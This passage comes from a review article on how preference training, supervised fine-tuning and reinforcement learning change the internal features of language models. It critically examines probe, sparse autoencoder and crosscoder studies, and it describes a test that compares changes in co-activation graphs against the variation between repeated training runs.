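| Qwen3-4B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |

KTO and GRPO raised accuracy in every model, while PPO and SimPO left it almost unchanged. DPO and ORPO lowered it by 3.6 to 5.8 percentage points in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3.

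Probe accuracy, like linear Fisher information, depends on how well a weighted sum of many units can distinguish inputs, so it can rise without any unit becoming more selective.

Differences in the data may also explain some of the results. Sinha and colleagues tested each method on pairs from that method's version of UltraFeedback. The KTO version contains separately labelled answers instead of matched pairs, so KTO's large gain could partly reflect an easier test. Comparisons are most reliable between methods that used the same version. Among these, GRPO scored about 10 points higher than PPO on Llama, and SimPO about 4 points higher than DPO.

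They attribute KTO's success to a setting that penalises undesirable answers more heavily than it rewards desirable ones. But they gave both kinds of answer a weight of 1.0 in these runs, so this can't be the reason. ORPO's results are also hard to interpret, because its learning rate was ten times that of DPO and it badly damaged Llama, whose average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and problem solving, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. KTO left that score almost unchanged, at 6.31, so a large rise in probe accuracy did not noticeably improve the model's answers.

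*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) measured how far apart a model's activations are for safe and harmful prompts. Every version of a Qwen-7B base model trained with the paper's methods separated the two groups more than the base model did. The method that learned from fixed data separated them more than the one that learned from the model's own answers. These results are a reason to doubt Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that training directly on pairs of answers tends to weaken such distinctions, although the two studies used different methods and measured different things.

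### Anchor features and crosscoder classes

Sinha and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for changes in individual features. For each model family, they trained an SAE on the starting model and chose as the "anchor" the feature with the highest average activation on content words. They then applied the same SAE to the further-trained versions. The anchor became much weaker after ORPO in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. After KTO, its activation varied more from input to input.

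One feature per family is too few to show a general trend, and the most active feature is unlikely to be very selective. A feature can also respond more weakly without becoming more selective. If its activation halves on every input, it still fires on the same inputs.

Sinha and colleagues report training small SAEs, with 4,096 features each, on only 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048. That makes about 98 steps, so training would have ended before the 100-step learning-rate warmup did. The anchors have numbers such as 15,132 and 6,910, which can't exist in a dictionary of 4,096 features, so at least one of the reported settings must be wrong.

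They also suggest that KTO and ORPO concentrate preference information in fewer, stronger features, which bears directly on sharpening. Every SAE kept 64 features per input, so the number of active features could not show this. They relied instead on the total size of the feature activations, which was 39.7 in the original Llama and 158.9 after KTO. But the first figure comes from layer 11 and the second from layer 24, and activations often grow from layer to layer. In Qwen and SmolLM3, the two families where they measured KTO and the starting model at the same layer, the total rose by only 5% and 3% respectively. These totals are also hard to compare because a separate SAE was trained on each model.

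Sinha and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on each pair of models, before and after preference training. They classified its features as shared or specific to one model, using the decoder-norm share and the angle between the two decoder directions. Shared features could keep their direction, become stronger or weaker, or rotate. Most features were shared. Sinha and colleagues link DPO's lower probe accuracy to shared features that rotated, and ORPO's to shared features that weakened.

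The classes are not reliable enough to support these explanations. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, a feature counted as specific to the trained model if its share was above 0.5, so a tiny difference could put an almost equally shared feature in the wrong class. In addition, about 95% of the features were dead, meaning they had stopped firing by the end of training. Llama's crosscoders had 24,576 features, eight times the 3,072 dimensions of its activations, but only about 1,140 were still active in the DPO run. Around 213 fired on each input, so the average surviving feature fired on nearly a fifth of the inputs, which is very broad for a feature meant to represent one concept.

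These crosscoders do have one advantage over the standard kind, because Sinha and colleagues gave each model its own encoder, so a feature could be active in one model and inactive in the other. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, uses the standard design, in which both models share a single list of feature activations. In 16 of Sinha and colleagues' 18 pairs, the average number of active features differed by fewer than three between the two models, out of more than 200. The two exceptions both involved ORPO, which raised the number in SmolLM3 and lowered it in Llama. There is little sign of a general move towards sparser activity, although some features could have narrowed while others broadened.

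### Why the DPO results differ

Side by side, the studies of DPO measure very different things:

| Study | Starting point | Measure | Result of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2 models | Weight length times bias | Higher in early layers, lower in later ones |
| Yan and colleagues | Pretrained Llama-2-7B | Decorrelation between inputs | Rises quickly, then declines |
| Lee and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2 medium | Weights and activation of toxic units | Weights almost the same, activation lower |
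| Yang and colleagues | Four pretrained models | Share of the effect due to toxic units | 2.5% to 24% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | Effect of removing an attention layer | Changes sign in 8 of 32 layers |
| Sinha and colleagues | Three instruction-tuned models | Accuracy of a linear probe | Lower in two models, level in one |

Decorrelation can rise and probe accuracy can fall in the same model, although these two results appear to conflict most clearly. Decorrelation compares activations for different texts, while the probe compares a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. If DPO moved the activations for different topics further apart and brought those for good and bad answers to each prompt closer together, decorrelation would rise and probe accuracy would fall.

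How well a model separates preferred from rejected answers before training may also matter. Llama and Qwen already did this well before Sinha and colleagues trained them, so further training could more easily worsen the separation than improve it. SmolLM3 started with the lowest accuracy and lost none with DPO, which fits this explanation, but three models are too few to test it.

The studies also differed in which weights they trained. In GPT-2, the offset that Lee and colleagues found came largely from changes to the value vectors in the MLP layers. Sinha and colleagues kept those weights fixed, so any offset in their models had to come from the attention layers. The product of weight length and bias therefore could not change in their experiment, though the units' responses still could.

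Decorrelation in Llama-2 rose and then fell during a single run, so the size of the apparent effect also depends on when training stops. The effect differs between layers too, but Sinha and colleagues compared each model at its own best layer, which was layer 11 in the original Llama and layer 13 after DPO.

None of these measures directly shows whether DPO makes features respond to a narrower range of inputs. That would require recording how often the same features fire on the same varied text before and after training. Chen and colleagues measured features this way and compared the effect of DPO with the differences between repeated training runs.

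## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same base model

Early experiments suggested that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining has built. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small language models on artificial strings, so they knew which abilities each model had learned. The models first learned to count letters in a string. In one version, they practised almost entirely on the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned them to count b, using strings that always contained one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1.

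Many of the models seem to have kept the ability to count a's after fine-tuning, even though they performed poorly when asked to do it. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made them better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. In most cases, a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there. But the old ability doesn't survive every kind of fine-tuning. With a learning rate ten times higher, the probe was less accurate in the models that had seldom been trained to count b's before fine-tuning.

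Models that write short stories showed a similar effect. One model had learned to write plot twists and then to avoid them, while the other's pretraining data contained no twists. Each put a twist in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the figure was 56% for the first model and 31% for the second.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B, on a task where the model has to name the object in one of seven boxes. The researchers found 72 attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) that matched the model's full accuracy of 66% when they replaced the output of every other head with its average. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the full accuracy to 82%. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone reached 72% or 73%, which was better than before but below the full models' accuracy.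 A new search in these models found 175 heads, including nearly all the original ones. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level.

Both experiments show that existing mechanisms remain after fine-tuning, but neither measured the range of inputs to which a neuron or head responds. A head could fetch objects more accurately because it had become more selective or because it received a clearer signal about where to attend.

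### The same problems but different lessons

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning on features. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In SFT, the models learned to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that had reached the right final answer. In reinforcement learning, with the GRPO algorithm, the models wrote their own solutions and earned a reward if the final answer was right.

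Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics, but SFT reduced its accuracy on everyday knowledge much more. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and 71.4% with reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with SFT and 76.1% with reinforcement learning.

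Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between the trained models solely to the training method, but the design doesn't quite justify this. All the models trained on the same problems, but the SFT models learned from text written by another model, while the RL models learned from their own. The learning rate was also 50 times higher in SFT. Either difference could produce larger changes inside the model, whatever the objective.

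### A crosscoder for three models

Shi and colleagues first trained a separate crosscoder on each pair of base and trained model. Such pairs can't show whether a feature that is new after SFT is also new after reinforcement learning, because separately trained crosscoders learn different dictionaries. Feature 2,026 in one need not match feature 2,026 in the other. They therefore trained a crosscoder on all three models at once. It computes a single list of feature activations from the three models' activations on the same text:

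f = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations of the base, SFT and reinforcement learning models, each W is one model's weight matrix, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Three decoders, one for each model, then rebuild the activations from f.

The model attribution score extends the decoder-norm share to three models. For the SFT model it is

score = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

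where each n is the size of the feature's decoder direction for one model, calculated by adding up the absolute values of its entries. These are three invented features:

| Sizes (base, SFT, reinforcement learning) | Scores | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Shared by all three |
| 0.1, 1.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | Specific to the SFT model |
| 0.1, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.475, 0.475 | Shared by the two trained models |

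In a comparison of only the base and SFT models, the last two features would have SFT shares of 0.95 and 0.90, so they would look almost the same.

In the two-model crosscoders, most features had a share close to 0.5 after either kind of training. After SFT, however, a substantial number had a share above 0.8, and some were close to 1. Others were close to 0, meaning the crosscoder used them almost only for the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. The three-model crosscoder and two-model crosscoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

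This is good evidence that the SFT models had moved further from their base models. It is weaker evidence about the number of new features, because Shi and colleagues used the L1 sparsity penalty, which Minder and colleagues found can make shared features look specific to one model. Shi and colleagues also trained each model only once with each method, so their comparison doesn't show how much two SFT runs would differ. Chen and colleagues address this problem.

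### Early and late features

Shi and colleagues saved each model five times during training and trained a crosscoder on each saved version together with the base model. For each version, they listed the 50 features with the highest share for the trained model. In SFT, many features from the first list were also in the last. In reinforcement learning, successive lists shared almost no features until late in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that features stabilise early in SFT, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising them.

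The first half of this conclusion is more convincing than the second. A top-50 list always contains 50 features, even if few are specific to the trained model. If an SFT model has 50 features with shares near 0.9 and the rest are near 0.5, small errors won't change the list. But if the highest shares after reinforcement learning are 0.56, 0.55 and 0.55, with hundreds of others just below, an error of 0.02 can change much of the list. The turnover could therefore come from training a new crosscoder at each stage rather than from changes in the model.

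Shi and colleagues warn that feature numbers from separate crosscoders don't correspond, but they describe no step for matching features between their five crosscoders. The strong overlap in SFT suggests that the numbers did correspond to some extent, perhaps because the crosscoders started from the same random weights.

### Removing and amplifying features

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help reinforcement learning carry over from mathematics to other subjects. From each of five question-answering tests, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They compared the two models' feature activations at the last token of each question and kept the features whose activation had risen most. Fifty features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B qualified on all five tests.

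They set these features to zero in the reinforcement learning models and, separately, raised them to a fixed high value in the base models. They tested only the selected questions, so the reinforcement learning models started at 100% correct and the base models at 0%. The table gives the changes in percentage points. They did not use the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test | Removed, Qwen3-4B | Removed, Qwen2.5-7B | Amplified, Qwen3-4B | Amplified, Qwen2.5-7B |
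|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The features clearly affect the answers, but the way the questions were chosen makes the effects look larger than they are. Each model started with either every question right or every question wrong, so its score could move in only one direction. If amplification scrambled the base model's answers, the model would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right by chance. Several of the gains are no larger than that, though the gains on SciQ are larger. Shi and colleagues report no control in which they removed or amplified the same number of other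 features.

There is also a problem with how they found the features, which was to pass each model's activations through its own part of the crosscoder's encoder and compare the results. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can produce false differences when two models are very similar. The crosscoder always receives both models' activations together during training, which constrains their combined contribution to a feature but does little to make the split even. For example, a feature might get 1.4 from one model and 0.6 from the other when their activations are identical. Reading the models separately would then show a false difference of 0.8.

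An error of this kind could appear on every test, because it comes from the crosscoder rather than the questions. It might explain some of the overlap between tests that led Shi and colleagues to call the features independent of the task. In Yu and colleagues' crosscoders, separate readings shared only about a third of their active features with a more reliable method. Whether the problem was as severe for Shi and colleagues depends on how similar their models' activations were.

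### Whether the new features are specialised

Shi and colleagues describe the features that SFT introduces as highly specialised, but their SFT score, like the decoder-norm share, doesn't measure selectivity. A feature that fires on a single technical term, once in 20,000 tokens, and one that fires throughout worked solutions, on one token in ten, could both have a score of 0.9, although the second fires two thousand times as often.

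Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features specific to one model can be broader than shared ones, so Shi and colleagues would need to measure how broad such features are.

Shi and colleagues could first compare how often SFT-specific and shared features fire in the crosscoders they already have. Firing frequency can differ enormously between features. In the most extreme sparse autoencoder that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examines, about a tenth of the features fired on more than 90% of inputs. The comparison would need varied text, since a feature for mathematical notation will look broad in a collection of mathematics problems and narrow in a collection of news articles. They would also need to check whether the inputs that activate a feature have one thing in common.

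This would show whether the new features are narrower than the old ones. It would not show whether training narrowed the old ones, because a standard crosscoder uses the same feature activations for all the models.

### Reading each model separately

Yu and colleagues solve the problem with a "swap readout". Their crosscoders have one slot for a small student model before training, another for the student after training and a third for its teacher. To read one version of the student, they put its activations in both student slots and leave the teacher's in place. The two student slots' total contribution is then correct, even if the crosscoder has divided it unevenly between them. They do the same with the other version and count how often each feature fires.

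The method was also applied to on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates its own answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. A student with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with three different teachers. On 3 million tokens of held-out text, between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used features changed their firing frequency by less than 20%. No feature that fired at least ten times appeared or disappeared.

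Some of the remaining features changed more. With one teacher, a feature for "Wait" and another for "So" and "Therefore" each fired 35% less often after training, while a third for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. The text was the same before and after training, so by this measure the first two features became narrower and the third broader. These words mark choices about what to do next, such as going back over a step or drawing a conclusion.

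That teacher was a version of the student trained with reinforcement learning, so it also provides evidence about that method. It had no features of its own, which supports Shi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning adds few. The same three features had changed in the same directions, by −34%, −36% and +52%. At least in this pair of models, the features that changed most did not all become narrower.

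Yu and colleagues also tested SFT but, unlike Shi and colleagues, found no model-specific features. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 704 correct solutions from a teacher, then trained a crosscoder on the model before and after fine-tuning. They suggest that the source of the solutions matters, since theirs came from the teacher that the student would later learn from. But they also used far fewer solutions than Shi and colleagues, trained small additional matrices instead of all the weights, and used a crosscoder without the L1 penalty. Any of these differences could explain the result.

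A change in how often existing features fire can still affect what a model does. Distillation worked better after this SFT stage. When Yu and colleagues added the stage's feature changes to a student that had skipped it, the student's average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. As a control, they added the same changes to the wrong features, which lowered the score to 15.9%. Shi and colleagues' interventions lack this kind of control.

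### Stronger and more varied pathways

Reinforcement learning may have a larger effect on how the parts of a model work together. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines four models with about 7 billion parameters, each trained with SFT and then with GRPO (two models), PPO or DPO.

They treated the model as a network of pathways. Every attention or MLP layer adds its output to a running total, and every later layer reads that total, so there is a pathway from each layer to each later one. To estimate how much a pathway matters, they calculated

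importance = −(gradient · output)

where the gradient shows how the loss would change if the input to the later layer changed. The loss measures how unlikely the model finds its own answer. If a layer's output is (2, 1) and the gradient is (−0.1, 0.05), the importance is 0.15, so removing the output would raise the loss by about 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues summarise these values in three ways. Activation intensity is their average size. Information complexity is the entropy of their distribution, which is higher when the values are more varied. Kurtosis is high when a few pathways matter far more than the rest. These are the results on College Math, a set of university-level problems, for the three models they could test on the longest stretch of each answer:

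| Training after SFT | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (Deepseek-Math) | 5.87 → 5.99 | 0.253 → 0.283 | 331 → 212 |
| PPO (Mistral) | 3.87 → 4.47 | 0.268 → 0.343 | 254 → 222 |
| DPO (Qwen2.5) | 3.71 → 3.53 | 0.111 → 0.105 | 915 → 748 |

GRPO and PPO increased intensity and complexity, with some exceptions on shorter stretches of text. DPO had no consistent effect on either. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, it raised complexity from 0.114 to 0.128 and left intensity almost unchanged. Kurtosis fell after all three methods, so the models depended less on a few dominant pathways.

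Zhang and colleagues think DPO differs because it learns from a fairly fixed set of answers, while the other methods keep generating new ones. This is plausible, but they had only one DPO model, and no other method started from the same SFT model, so the difference could come from Qwen2.5 or its training data. They also trained a smaller model with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures, which control how random its answers are. At the higher temperature, intensity rose less and accuracy on GSM8K ended at about 36.5% instead of 51.2%. They see this as evidence that stronger pathways cause better performance, but the higher temperature also made the training signal noisier, which could have held back both intensity and accuracy.

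These measures are indirect evidence about selectivity. A pathway carries the whole output of a layer, which may contain thousands of features. Its importance can also double because the gradient doubles, even if no activation changes. The results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's computation in fewer places, but individual features could have become more or less selective at the same time.

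### An old direction with a new use

A feature can stay much the same while the model learns to use it differently. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found an example in backtracking, where a model stops and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained by SFT on a stronger reasoning model's worked solutions.

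The researchers ran the base model on 300 of the fine-tuned model's solutions. At layer 10, they averaged the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, then subtracted its average activations elsewhere in the text to get a direction. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect.

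Applying the same procedure to the fine-tuned model's activations gave a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model therefore already represented something related to backtracking, and fine-tuning trained later layers to use it. Many researchers propose a similar change in readout to explain human perceptual learning. The direction doesn't directly make the word "wait" more likely, so it seems to represent something more abstract.

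It is also not very selective. Ward and colleagues found it active across much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where the model did. They suggest that it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. They caution that they studied only one fine-tuned model.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found apparently new features in the same model. They trained a crosscoder on it and its base model, then selected the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Both groups contained many shared features, but the second had more that were specific to the fine-tuned model. Amplifying one of these made the model return to its original approach to a problem. They warn that their crosscoder, which used the L1 penalty, separates shared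 from specific features imperfectly. Fine-tuning may have added features alongside the repurposed direction, or the crosscoder may have classified a partly rotated direction as new.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports a broader change in models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. It divides a model's activations during a worked solution into a few recurring states and tracks the switches between them. The pattern of switches was more differentiated in models fine-tuned for reasoning than in their base models, and transferring this pattern to base models improved their answers to difficult problems. The pattern could change even if every feature kept responding to the same inputs, because a model that checks its work more often would pass through the same states in a different order.

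## A test for narrowing against repeated training runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings produce slightly different models because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. The difference between a base model and one trained version of it therefore reflects both the training method and chance. Most studies of post-training, such as *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, train each model once per method, so they cannot separate the two. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes the lack of repeated runs to their cost.

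The effect of chance can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, built a series of training sets to make a model reason better in Greek. When they trained one configuration three times with different seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. In other cases chance matters much less. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) compared how two training sets affected a measure of bias in a model's activations. The averages for the two sets differed by 0.38, while repeated runs on the same set had standard deviations of only 0.013 and 0.024.

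Chen and colleagues apply this comparison to features. They ask how large a change must be to exceed the difference between two runs of the same training recipe, and separately check whether the usual signs of narrowing appear.

### Counting changed links between features

All the main runs start from Qwen3-1.7B and train it to call software functions. Four SFT runs take 29 steps each on 900 examples. Four DPO runs take 12 steps on 398 pairs of answers, and four more continue to 60 steps, with a measurement at step 29. The SFT and DPO runs use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, here equal to 0.37% of the model's parameters. Six GRPO runs train all the weights for 100 to 300 steps, one of them with a modified reward.

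Chen and colleagues give every model the same 500 passages of general text and record its activations at the last position of each passage. Two SAEs, one for layer 14 and one for layer 22, convert these activations into features, with 50 active at each layer. Both SAEs were trained only on the base model, so a given feature is the same direction in every model.

For each passage, the researchers multiply the activation of each active layer-14 feature by that of each active layer-22 feature and keep the 2,000 largest products. They then average each pair's product over all 500 passages. If two features have activations of 3 and 4 on one passage and are never active together on the others, their average is 12/500, or 0.024. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages become the edges of a co-activation graph.

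The distance between two models is the share of edges that their graphs don't have in common:

D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph)

If 300 edges drop out and 300 others replace them, the graphs share 9,700 of 10,300 edges, and D is 0.058.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of features matched closely even between two SAEs trained on the same model, so separate SAEs would have been hard to compare. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the unmatched features lie in regions of activation space that do recur, even though the individual directions differ. Quality scores can be noisy too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), some scores varied by less than 0.3% and others by up to 39% across five repeated tests of a single SAE.

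### What a few runs can show

A change counts as larger than chance variation if the trained model is further from the base model than any two repeated training runs are from each other. However, even a very large distance provides limited statistical evidence.

With only two trained runs, A and B, there are three distances to compare: base to A, base to B, and A to B. One of three unequal distances is always the shortest, so one of the three models is always the odd one out. If A to B is the shortest, the odd one out is the base. This can look like an effect of training, but it would happen with a probability of 1/3 even if the base were just like another run. Making the other two distances ten times longer would not change that probability.

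With k runs there are k + 1 models, and at most one of them can be further from all the others than the others are from each other. The probability that this model is the base is therefore at most 1/(k + 1), and the test can't guarantee a p-value below that. With four runs, this limit is 1/5. The six distances between those runs don't lower it, because they all come from the same four models. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes 19 runs.

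This argument treats the base as one more run, but every run starts from the base, so the test can miss a change that all runs share. Suppose every run replaces 180 edges, and 90 of the replacements are the same each time. Each run then differs from the base by 180 edges. Any two runs also differ by 180 edges, because each has 90 replacements of its own. The base does not stand out, even though half of each run's replacements are shared by all runs. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a result inside the range as a failure to detect a change rather than as evidence that nothing changed.

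### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

These are the distances for each method:

| Model and training | Between runs | From the base | Runs outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen, SFT, 20 runs | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen, SFT of all weights | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
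| Qwen, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT passes the test clearly. Each SFT run replaced about 300 edges, while two runs differed from each other by about 180. If the changes peculiar to each run don't overlap, roughly two-thirds of the replaced edges were the same every time. The count of five in the first row includes an earlier run with a different seeding method. The set of 20 runs brings the p-value down to 1/21, just under 0.05. The preregistered Llama result shows that the effect isn't limited to one model or one set of SAEs.

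DPO's distance from the base is close to the variation between its own training runs. That distance hardly grew between 12 and 60 steps, so the varying counts in the last column mean little. The counts also depend on the hardware. Chen and colleagues first obtained counts of 0, 2 and 4, which looked like an effect that built up with training. They later found that computing the same graph on a different type of graphics processor shifted it by about 0.037, as much as a new training run would. When they rebuilt all the graphs on one type of processor, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim of a build-up.

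Comparing SFT and DPO directly at 29 steps doesn't require treating the base model as another run. Every SFT run moved further than every DPO run, 1.8 times as far on average. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 1/35. But DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, which by itself would make DPO move the model less. The training data also differed, so the comparison is between two training recipes and can't isolate the effect of the objective.

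The GRPO runs differed from the base model no more than they differed from each other. GRPO still raised accuracy on 100 new function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%. After SFT it was 64%, a gain that could be due to chance. But the graphs come from general text, where training on function calls may have little effect. The researchers also built graphs from function-calling prompts, but these varied about 25 times as much from run to run. Even SFT didn't stand out from that variation, so this version of the test could not have detected a GRPO effect of similar size.

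Another possibility is that reinforcement learning acts mostly on later layers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied one fixed SAE per layer to 13 successive versions of an instruction-tuned Qwen model during GRPO. The changes were small and gradual, and about ten features accounted for most of them. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The graphs for Qwen3-1.7B stop at layer 22.

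### Where SFT changed the graph

The edges that SFT removed mostly involve very unselective features. The base model and all six GRPO models had 138 edges that the SFT model lacked. Of these, 86 led to a single layer-22 feature for digits, blank space and markup, which fires on 62% of tokens. The two layer-14 features that lost the most weight fire on 55% and 98% of tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that SFT may teach the model to give less weight to boilerplate, but an edge can weaken without either of its features becoming more selective.

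The effect may be partly due to narrow training data. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training on a narrow topic biases a model's activations even on unrelated text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 900 function-calling examples could have introduced such biases.

The test also doesn't depend on an SAE's learned features. When the researchers replaced the SAEs with equally sparse random directions, SFT stood out just as clearly from the GRPO runs. The test therefore measures a change in the arrangement of activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that an SAE trained on the base model gives considerably different feature activations after SFT, even though the raw activations stay very similar.

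To find out whether the changed graph reflects a changed mechanism, Chen and colleagues ran a causal test on 4,816 new passages. They replaced the activations of the layer-14 features that had edges only in the SFT graph with activations from another passage. With the full 10,000 edges, this altered the SFT model's predictions 12 times as much on average as doing the same to random features that fire equally often. The ratio of medians was 3.5.

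These features clearly matter, but they may have mattered just as much before training. The researchers therefore compared them, in both models, with features that had edges only in the base graph. If SFT had built a new mechanism on the first group, that group's advantage over the second should have been larger in the SFT model than in the base model. It was slightly smaller with 10,000 and 5,000 edges. With 2,000 edges, the second group had less effect than random features, so the comparison wasn't valid. The test did not establish that SFT had changed the mechanism.

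### Concentration that was already there

Some behavioural studies suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favour answers it could already produce. Chen and colleagues ask whether the model's features narrow too. They first measure concentration, the last of the five meanings of "sharper", as the share of the graph's total weight that goes to a few layer-22 features.

In the GRPO model, the top 1% of active features received 42.9% of the weight, almost the same as the 42.7% in the starting model. SFT lowered the share slightly, to 41.6%. Shuffling the GRPO model's weights among the edges gave only about 33%, so without the starting model for comparison, a researcher might have credited reinforcement learning with concentrating the model's activity. The Gini coefficient changed by at most 0.005 in the five trained versions with a reported value.

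The starting model may have had some post-training, although the paper describes it as only pretrained. When the researchers used it to write answers for the DPO pairs, it at first produced long reasoning passages like those Qwen3 models learn to write in post-training. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this one model. The base version of Gemma-2-2B has a Gini coefficient of 0.708, close to the starting model's 0.728, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.780.

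Concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient, was similar in the two Qwen models, at 0.728 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.719 for the 8-billion one. The top 1% of features received 71% of the weight in the smaller model and 84% in the larger. But the larger model's dictionary was twice as wide, so its top 1% covered 655 features instead of 328, a problem the Gini coefficient avoids.

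### Measures of narrowing

The more direct measures come from how often and how strongly features fire on about 32,000 tokens of text. Besides L0 and the two Gini coefficients, they include usage entropy, which is high when activity is spread evenly over many features. The Gemma columns compare the base model with Google's instruction-tuned version, which went through much heavier training:

| Measure | If features narrow | Qwen base | Change after SFT | Change after GRPO | Gemma base | Change after instruction tuning |
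|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Falls | 50.0 | Fixed | Fixed | 184.8 | +13.8 |
| Gini, firing frequency | Rises | 0.683 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.494 | −0.007 |
| Gini, average activation | Rises | 0.733 | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.643 | +0.002 |
| Usage entropy | Falls | 0.895 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.950 | 0.000 |

In Qwen, every measure that could vary changed by less than 1%. The choice of text mattered far more than training. Using worked solutions to school mathematics problems raised the Gini coefficient for firing frequency from 0.683 to 0.840, while SFT and GRPO changed it by no more than 0.0004. When Chen and colleagues measured four GRPO runs on one type of processor, the changes in both Gini coefficients and in usage entropy were no larger than the differences between runs.

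Because the Qwen SAEs fix L0 at 50, they can't show a general narrowing. If some features fire less after training, others must fire more.

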